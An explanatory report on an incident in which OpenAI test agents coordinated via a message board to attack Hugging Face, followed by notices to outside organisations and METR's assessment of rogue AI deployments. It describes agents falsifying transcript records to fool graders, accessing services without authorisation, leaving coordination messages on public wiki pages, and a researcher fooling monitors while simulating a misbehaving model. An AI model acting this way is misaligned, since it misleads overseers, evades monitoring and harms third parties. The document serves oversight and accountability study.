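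The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched for these tests. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals cover several days, and fewer agents were running at any one time.

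The number of agents in the evidence depended heavily on how OpenAI searched for transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by looking for signs of the break-in. For the third, it searched for any transcript that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, more than four times as many as the first set.

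To test whether this larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is a good check because the board and the transcripts are separate records, but it measures the share of messages found, not the share of agents. The set could be missing a larger share of the agents if those agents wrote very little.

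In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record to show a different command from the one they ran. In one example, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to fool the program they thought would score their work. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to recognise, but they missed at least one known case and might have missed subtler ones.

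OpenAI's account seems to differ. The company says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, while Wijk and colleagues say agents altered outputs in the transcripts they reviewed. Both could be true if the logs correctly stored the false output that the tool returned. Either way, an operator can't rely on such a transcript alone to establish what an agent did before it stopped.

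The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. Agents using the same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose, although they saw no sign of this. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what the investigators published.

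They couldn't explain why many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The cause would matter to an operator, because a run that has reached its limit is finished, whereas one that has crashed might restart.

### Notices to other organisations

OpenAI initially said, in late July, that its agents had accessed four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. It then began a wider review of what its models had done on the internet during training and testing. On 25 September it said it had notified dozens of third parties, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. In its next update, it said it had notified more than 100 by 26 September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026).

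OpenAI sends a notice if a model got around security controls without permission or made a service less available. It also sends one when it is unsure whether data was public. The company says a notice doesn't necessarily mean that a model reached private information or compromised a system, so these figures don't show that more than 100 organisations suffered a break-in.

Notices to affected organisations can take months to arrive. In June, OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian public bodies in unauthorised ways. OpenAI found this in mid-August and notified the bodies between 10 and 24 September. By then it was too late for the bodies to help stop the agents, though they could still check their systems and remove anything the agents had left.

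This cleanup may matter for future agents too. MeriTalk reports that models used public wiki pages as shared message boards. If those messages stay online, a later agent with internet access might find and use them, as agents did with the material in Artifactory. OpenAI has not reported any later agent using the wiki messages.

The review covers about 50 petabytes of records. According to Infobae, it uses nearly 7,000 graphics processors, costs more than half a million dollars a day, and includes three rounds of AI filtering before people look at the results. Few organisations could afford a search on this scale, so keeping records that are easy to search from the start makes sense.

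Other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, had similar incidents. Anthropic's first search missed one of its incidents. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a security test. Meta blamed a configuration error that gave the model internet access, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

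### METR's assessment of four companies

A few months before these events, METR examined whether agents inside AI companies could start running without anyone's knowledge. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

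METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

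Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the plan would have been detected almost immediately if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes. Because models of the time had to reason in text to solve difficult problems, METR judged that it would be very hard for them to fool monitors that could read their reasoning.

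The assessment was also limited as a form of accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, and companies could remove confidential information about themselves. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its conclusions, partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

The July incident is only a partial test of METR's judgement. OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, though the company didn't know about their attack. OpenAI stopped the runs once it treated the problem as urgent, which is consistent with METR's judgement. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither published account describes an organised attempt to survive the shutdown. An agent trying to keep running might have been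 much harder to stop.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its reviews that autumn had narrower subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, used much more confidential data but covered the automation of AI research.

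Neither review replaces the four-company assessment, which describes models from early in the year. Later that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.
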